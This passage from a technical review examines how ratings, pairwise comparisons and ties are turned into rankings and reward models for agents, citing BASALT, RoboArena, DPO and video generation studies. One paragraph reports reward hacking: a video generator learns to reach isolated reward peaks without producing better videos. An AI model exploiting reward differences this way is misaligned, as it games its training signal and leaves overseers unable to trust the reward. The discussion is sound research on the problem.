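| Very hard (*d* = 5) | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

At every difficulty level, A succeeds where B fails about 2.7 times as often as B succeeds where A fails. But on very easy and very hard tasks, the two so rarely get different results that a study would need thousands of trials to detect A's advantage. RoboArena's evaluators had to name a preference even when both policies failed. If preferences split evenly whenever both policies succeeded or both failed, A would win 62% of comparisons on medium tasks and 50.6% on very easy or very hard ones. The Bradley–Terry model would then put A's lead at 87 points on medium tasks and 4 points on the others, although neither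 policy has changed. A policy compared with its opponents mostly on very hard tasks would therefore look closer to them in ability than it is.

The fitting program works without labels for task difficulty. It sorts the comparisons into hidden groups, 60 by default, by alternating between two steps: estimating how likely each comparison is to belong to each group, and adjusting the strengths, difficulties and other terms to fit those estimates.

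The model has more than 500 parameters, which is a lot to estimate from 612 answers. Of these, 420 are adjustments, one for each of the seven policies in each of the 60 groups, and the rest are strengths, difficulties and group sizes. To limit overfitting, the model penalises large strengths and adjustments, so the ranking depends partly on how heavy those penalties are.

Another weakness of the formulas is that the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie no longer add up to one after Atreya and colleagues add a tie term like Davidson's. For the very hard task above, with the tie parameter at its starting value, they add up to 3.5%. The model therefore assigns a low probability to every possible answer in a very hard or very easy group, so the fit will tend to move comparisons into groups of medium difficulty. The model still matched the reference ranking better than plain Bradley–Terry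 did, so it seems useful for ranking policies, but its estimates of task difficulty are less trustworthy.

### Averaging scores instead

Researchers with absolute ratings can simply rank agents by their average score. Milani and colleagues argue against doing so for BASALT. They ask how to score an agent that completes only part of a task and how to calibrate scores across agents. Written criteria for each score resolve much of the first problem, and statistical adjustment can resolve much of the second. But averaging also depends on an assumption that comparisons avoid.

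That assumption is about how the scale's levels are spaced. Suppose agent A always makes a waterfall but never photographs it, which earns a 3 every time on the five-point scale proposed earlier. Agent B scores 5 in 40% of its episodes, by making an attractive waterfall and taking a good picture of it, and scores 1 in the rest, where it does nothing. A averages 3.0 and B averages 2.6. If the researchers instead value the five levels at 0, 10, 30, 80 and 100 points, A averages 30 and B averages 40, so B comes first even though the episodes are the same.

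Pairwise comparisons don't require deciding how far apart the rating levels are, but they don't settle which agent is better either, because they count a win by one level as much as a win by four. A would beat B in 60% of pairs however good B's successes were. A success rate avoids the question of spacing only because it has two levels. Averaging RoboArena's progress scores assumes equal spacing, since it treats a rise from 0 to 20 as equal to a rise from 80 to 100.

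Differences in leniency between raters can also distort averages. If every rater scores every agent equally often, leniency affects all agents alike and cancels out. Otherwise, researchers have to estimate it. Suppose a generous rater gives A 3.8 and B 2.8, while a strict rater gives A 2.2 and C 1.7. The raw averages are 3.0 for A, 2.8 for B and 1.7 for C, which puts C 1.1 points behind B. Both raters scored A, and the strict rater's score was 1.6 lower. Adding 1.6 to the strict rater's scores raises C to 3.3, half a point ahead of B.

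With real data, a regression with one term for each agent and one for each rater makes this adjustment for all agents and raters at once. It works better than subtracting each rater's average, which would penalise an agent for being scored alongside strong ones. In this example, subtraction would halve C's lead over B to a quarter of a point. The regression requires raters to have scored some of the same agents, or to be linked through a chain of other raters who have. If the two raters here had no agent in common and no such link, nobody could tell whether C was worse or its rater was stricter.

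The correction assumes that each rater's standard stays fixed. Chen and colleagues found that the same Chatbot Arena voters became harsher over time, so the model for a study that lasts many months also needs a term for the date.

### What to publish with a ranking

None of the comparison models can show whether an agent is good enough to use. Adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction, so no particular rating stands for success. As the earlier waterfall calculation showed, two agents that nearly always fail can have the same win rates as two that nearly always succeed. Human experts and an agent that acts at random are useful reference points. In BASALT's 2022 ranking, the experts averaged 2.17 and 2.43, GoUp 0.73 and the random agent −1.35. But GoUp's score doesn't measure how often it built a proper animal pen.

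A ranking should therefore come with each agent's failure rate, measured by a separate question about each episode. If the form had no such question, the next best figure is the share of pairs in which neither agent did anything relevant. In the example with 40 ties, a reader who learns only that A leads by 105 points would probably not guess that neither agent did anything relevant in 30 of the 100 pairs.

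Researchers should also refit the ranking under all four treatments of ties, both with and without the no-relevant-action answers. This costs very little compared with collecting the ratings. If the order stays the same, they can report that in one sentence. If two agents swap places, the study hasn't established which is better, and publishing one above the other would hide that. Researchers should then rewatch a sample of the tied pairs and record why each was judged a tie, since collecting more comparisons on the same form would make each conflicting ranking more precise without resolving the conflict.

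## Training a reward model on ratings, comparisons and ties

Researchers can use people's answers both to rank existing agents and to build a reward model for training the next agent. What that agent learns depends on how researchers turn each answer into a training signal.

### From an answer to a training signal

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model is a neural network that assigns a number to every moment of a clip. A clip's score is the sum of these numbers. Let *d* be the left clip's score minus the right clip's. The model predicts that the rater will prefer the left clip with the Bradley–Terry probability:

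*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>)

The rater's answer becomes a target, *μ*, which is 1 for "left", 0 for "right" and one half for a tie. Training reduces the following loss:

loss = −*μ* ln *P* − (1 − *μ*) ln(1 − *P*)

The slope of this loss with respect to *d* is *P* − *μ*. Training raises *d* when the slope is negative and lowers it when the slope is positive. The table shows the effect of each answer when the model scores the left clip at 2 and the right clip at 1, so *d* = 1 and *P* = 0.73.

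| Rater's answer | Target | Loss | Slope | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 | It widens. |
| Right | 0 | 1.31 | 0.73 | It shrinks quickly. |
| Tie | ½ | 0.81 | 0.23 | It shrinks. |
| Can't tell | none | none | none | None, because the pair is left out. |

For a tie, the slope is *P* − 0.5, which is zero only when the two scores are equal. A tie therefore acts like half a vote for each clip.

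Christiano and colleagues also assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the effect of a single careless answer. If the model scores the left clip six points higher and a rater carelessly answers "right", the assumption reduces the slope of the loss from almost 1 to about 0.04. For a tie at a gap of 1, it reduces the slope from 0.23 to 0.18.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with this method on 700 human answers performed nearly as well as agents trained on the tasks' true scores, though each human result comes from a single training run. Contractors gave most of the answers, taking three to five seconds each, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two tasks. A simulated rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true score was at most about twice as efficient as people, and on one task people did better. Results on seven Atari games,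 with 5,500 human answers per game, were more mixed, and in one game the agent never got past the first level.

### Why a tie can't teach that an episode is bad

The loss depends only on *d*. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons therefore determine scores only up to an additive constant. Christiano and colleagues handle this by shifting the rewards so that their average is zero.

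If two agents asked to build a waterfall both stand still and their comparison is recorded as a tie, the reward model learns to score the two episodes equally. Training would move scores of 2 and 1 towards 1.5, and scores of −8 and −9 towards −8.5. The model can learn that standing still is worse than building a waterfall only from other comparisons, in which an idle agent loses to a more capable one.

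Early in training, there may be no comparisons in which raters prefer one clip to the other. In the robot experiments, a quarter of all comparisons came from an untrained agent. In the waterfall task, an untrained agent would almost never build a waterfall, so most pairs would show two failures. If raters called every pair a tie, the reward model could fit their answers perfectly by giving every clip the same score, and the agent would have nothing to learn from. Christiano and colleagues note that ties are informative as long as they aren't too common.

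The problem is worse when a recorded tie hides a preference. Suppose one agent produces a trickle of water and the other stands still. Of ten raters, six answer "both bad", three prefer the trickle and one prefers the idle agent. If the researchers count "both bad" as a tie, with half a vote for each agent, the trickle gets six of the ten votes and the best-fitting reward gap is ln(6/4) = 0.41. If they leave those answers out, the gap is ln(3/1) = 1.10, so counting them as ties removes nearly two thirds of the reward for a first step towards the goal.

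The missing constant can also affect what the agent learns. If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every moment makes no difference to learning. But if an agent can end its episode early, a positive constant rewards it for continuing and a negative one rewards it for finishing quickly. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments, but they did so because the timing of an episode's end gave away information about the task.

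Absolute ratings can supply the missing level. In one simple method, the model predicts the probability that a rater will accept an episode as 1/(1 + e<sup>−*R*</sup>), where *R* is the episode's score. A score of zero then marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. The table shows the slopes for two failed episodes that the model wrongly scores at 2 and 1.

| Rater's answers | Slope for the score of 2 | Slope for the score of 1 | Effect |
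|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 0.23 | −0.23 | The scores move towards each other. |
| Both unacceptable | 0.88 | 0.73 | Both scores fall. |
| Tie, and both unacceptable | 1.11 | 0.50 | Both scores fall and the gap shrinks. |

### Losses that include ties

A target of one half doesn't account for the possibility that raters need a noticeable gap before they name a winner. The Rao–Kupper model, used earlier for rankings, represents this threshold with its parameter θ. Researchers can turn the model into a loss by taking the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the rater's answer. The table compares the slopes.

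| Loss | "Left", gap of 1 | Tie, gap of 1 | "Left", gap of 3 | Tie, gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of one half | −0.27 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | −0.52 | 0.37 | −0.13 | 0.85 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 5 | −0.65 | 0.28 | −0.20 | 0.79 |

At a gap of 1, the biggest change is for wins. If raters often declare ties, a rater who names a winner has probably seen a large difference, so the loss pushes the scores further apart.

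*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that ignoring the threshold makes the learned gaps too small. The proof assumes that raters follow the Rao–Kupper model but have to choose a winner, and toss a coin whenever they would have declared a tie. With θ = 5, a model trained on these choices learns a gap of 0.58 for a true gap of 1, and 4.06 for a true gap of 5. Giving ties a target of one half has the same average effect as the coin toss, so it shrinks the gaps equally.

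This shrinkage can change which risks an agent takes, even though it keeps episodes in the same order. For example, a careful plan might always end 1 point above failure, while a gamble ends 5 points above failure 18% of the time and otherwise fails. The careful plan has the higher average true score (1 against 0.90), but a model that learned its scores from comparisons with failed episodes would give the gamble the higher average (0.73 against 0.58).

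Liu, Ge and Zhu found that language models learned better from data with ties when the loss included ties. They name the lack of human-labelled ties as their main limitation, since other language models supplied the tie labels.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also used automatic labels in their work on direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It treats the increase in an answer's probability since the start of training as the answer's reward. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made the translations worse, but adding them to variants of DPO based on the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models did not.

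In this experiment, ordinary DPO treated the slightly higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the winner. The result is evidence against recording near-ties as wins, but it doesn't test Christiano's target of one half. Including ties also kept the trained models closer to their starting point, which makes sense because a tie doesn't train the model to favour either answer more than it already did.

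### Results with ties from human raters

The best evidence from people concerns generated videos, which raters have to watch, as they do agent recordings. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements on 182,000 pairs of short videos made from written descriptions. Professional raters chose a winner or a tie for visual quality, motion and how well the video matched its description. They also scored each video from 1 to 5, so the researchers could train reward models on either comparisons or scores from the same people.

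They trained three models: one to predict the scores, one with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and one with the Rao–Kupper loss. They then tested how often each model agreed with human answers on about 26,500 new pairs. For pairs that could be ties, they counted a model's prediction as a tie if the gap between its two scores was below a threshold, which they chose to give that model its best result.

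| Test | Trained on scores | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality, with ties | 54.2% | 52.3% | 60.5% |
| Visual quality, without ties | 73.6% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Motion, with ties | 61.2% | 59.4% | 64.6% |
| Motion, without ties | 65.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Match with description, with ties | 52.6% | 53.1% | 53.6% |
| Match with description, without ties | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
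| Overall quality, with ties | 58.4% | 61.2% | 61.5% |
| Overall quality, without ties | 70.2% | 72.6% | 73.4% |

Modelling ties helped most for visual quality and motion, where it raised agreement by 8 and 5 points respectively when ties counted, but lowered it by about one point on the pairs with a winner. For overall quality it made almost no difference when ties counted. The Bradley–Terry model's 59.4% for motion was barely above the 59.1% that random scores reached in the same test. Random scores could reach that level only if about 59% of the pairs were ties, so the model did hardly better than a program that always answers "tie".

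Recognising ties matters because an agent will exploit any difference in reward, including differences that raters don't see or care about. *SoliReward* (2025) argues that training only on wins and losses creates isolated peaks in the reward, which a video generator learns to reach without making better videos. Training on ties as well may reduce this problem but doesn't remove it. Liu, Liu and colleagues warn that their model, trained with ties, can still give high scores to videos that people find markedly worse.

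Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) derived ties indirectly, from ratings, in *Reward Lightning*, a method for generating videos faster. Five professional raters scored videos from 1 to 3 on visual quality, motion and match with the description. The researchers added up the scores, giving double weight to motion and match, and recorded a tie if the totals differed by at most one point. Two videos that differ only by one level of visual quality therefore count as tied, even though the rater saw a difference.

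The researchers discarded any pair in which neither video scored at least 2 on all three aspects. This stops the model from learning that two poor videos are merely equal, but it also loses the information that they are poor. Of the 64,390 pairs in the data, 17,000 have winners set by rule rather than by human judgement. For example, a real video always beats a generated one.

Modelling ties raised the reward model's accuracy (measured with ties included) from 71.9% to 72.2% on one benchmark and from 56.4% to 59.9% on another. These figures follow the labels in the paper's main results, because the table comparing the two losses appears to have its labels reversed. It is unclear how the tie loss was used in training, since the paper's overall formula contains only terms for wins. Both video studies compare the losses by the reward model's accuracy, so the comparisons don't show whether a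 generator trained with the tie-aware reward model makes better videos.

### Choosing the tie parameter

Both video studies set the tie parameter, θ, to 5. Cheng and colleagues call it *k*, but they use the Rao–Kupper formula for ties. In that model, two equally good items tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), or two thirds when θ = 5. Chen, Yang and colleagues instead assumed that equally good items tie half the time, which gives θ = 3.

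This probability is also the highest tie rate the model can produce, so researchers can use it to check whether a value of θ is possible for their data. Ties made up 59% of the motion comparisons, which requires a θ of at least 3.9. A value of 3 would be too low, and 5 would fit if most pairs were close. BASALT's draw rate of 44% on the pen task requires a θ of at least 2.6.

Setting θ too high distorts the reward gaps. In the earlier example with 40 wins for A, 20 for B and 40 ties, the fitted θ is 2.45 and the gap is 0.49. Fixing θ at 5 raises the gap by 66%, to 0.81. If all gaps grew by the same proportion, the usual rescaling of rewards would correct this. But for a pair with 80 wins for A, 10 for B and 10 ties, fixing θ at 5 raises the gap by only 30%, so the reward model exaggerates small differences relative to large ones.

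Researchers should therefore fit θ along with the reward model, or at least compare predicted and observed tie rates on pairs held out of training. The identical pairs recommended earlier give a more direct estimate. If raters call 30% of those pairs ties, θ should be about 1.3/0.7 = 1.9, far below 5. Either way, the estimate should exclude answers such as "both bad". Otherwise, a high failure rate will inflate θ, as if raters couldn't see small differences.

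### Training on ratings of single episodes

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents without any comparisons. Raters watched one clip at a time and put it in a class such as "bad" or "good". The method fits a reward model to these ratings in three steps:

1. The model scores every rated clip, and the program rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
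2. The program sorts the clips by score and draws boundaries that match the rater's proportions. If a rater called seven of ten clips bad, the boundary lies between the seventh and the eighth.
3. The program calculates how probable each class is for each clip, given where its score lies between the boundaries, and training raises the probability of the class the rater chose.

The probability that a clip belongs to a class with boundaries *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> is proportional to e<sup>−*k*(*x* − *b*<sub>1</sub>)(*x* − *b*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>, where *x* is the clip's rescaled score and *k* reflects how consistent raters are. If the boundary between bad and good is 0.6 and *k* is 10, a clip that scores 0.8 has an 88% probability of being good.

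Adding 100 to every clip's score doesn't change the rescaled scores from the first step, so this method doesn't determine the constant either. The boundary marks where "good" begins, but an agent trained only on the rewards has no access to it. Researchers who need the absolute level could shift the scores so that the boundary lies at zero.

Twenty people with no experience of the tasks tested the method on three simulated robots. Seven taught Cheetah to run, seven taught Swimmer to swim, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons for Cheetah and better for Swimmer. Both formats produced backflips, and the researchers thought the backflip learned from ratings looked more like what they had wanted.

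People gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, so each agent trained on ratings had about 60% more answers to learn from. But a comparison covers two clips, and comparing a pair took 6.9 seconds, while rating two clips took 8.6, the same ratio as in Wolfert and Kucherenko's study of gesturing figures. Participants found comparisons more demanding but liked the two formats equally.

It is less clear how many classes to offer. When one of the researchers rated Cheetah clips, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, based on three runs for each number of classes. In experiments with simulated raters, more classes helped on one task and hurt on another. White and colleagues suspect that more classes hurt on the second task because they had given the simulated raters evenly spaced class boundaries.

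These results seem to conflict with those of Liu, Liu and colleagues, who found that comparisons trained better reward models than scores did at every amount of data. But White and colleagues gave people equal time for each format and evaluated the trained agents. Liu, Liu and colleagues used the same videos for both formats and tested the reward models on comparisons, which favours models trained on comparisons. Their model trained on scores also had to predict each rating directly, so differences in the raters' leniency remained in its data.

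Christiano and colleagues tested scores free of leniency and noise by training the reward model on each clip's true total reward. On the robot tasks, comparisons still worked much better, probably because the totals varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better. These results come from a simulated rater and concern only how well a model can learn from each kind of answer.

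Later methods build on the work of White and colleagues. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the rated clips to guide the agent directly, aiming to make its behaviour more like the high-rated clips than the low-rated ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) again uses only ratings of single episodes as feedback.

### Learning from both kinds of answer

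White and colleagues point out that their model isn't designed to distinguish between clips in the same class. They suggest training an agent on ratings first, so that it quickly learns what is broadly good, and then using comparisons to refine its behaviour.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines ratings and comparisons in a single reward model for written answers. For each answer, the model predicts the probability of each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that one answer beats another is the probability that its rating is higher. For example, if the first answer is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4, and the second a 2 or a 3, the first wins 75% of the time and the ratings are equal 25% of the time. The training loss uses only the probability of a win, although the probability of equal ratings would be a natural estimate of the chance of a tie.

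Training on comparisons alone pushes preferred answers towards the top of a fixed scale and rejected ones towards the bottom, even if both are poor, so the scores have no absolute meaning. The researchers therefore label some answers "good", "normal" or "bad", and train the model to score each one in the matching part of the scale. The rest of the data can be comparisons alone.

Adding these labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on the size of the model. When the average included a fourth benchmark, which probably overlaps with training data, three of the four models scored slightly worse with the labels than without them. Such small changes are unsurprising, because tests of which answer is better don't measure whether a model rates two bad answers as bad.

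For agents, *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a single policy on both numerical rewards and comparisons. Its comparison loss needs no reward model and raises the probability that the agent would take the actions in the preferred episode, relative to those in the rejected one. The numerical rewards are for individual steps, whereas a person's rating covers a whole episode, so the method doesn't by itself show how to combine human ratings and comparisons.

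The combined loss for acceptability and ties described earlier is one way to do so, but it makes the reward model sensitive to raters' leniency again. If a strict rater judges mostly early episodes and a generous one mostly late episodes, the model's rewards may show the agent improving when only the rater has changed. Fitting a separate acceptance boundary for each rater can correct for this, as rater terms do in a regression on scores.
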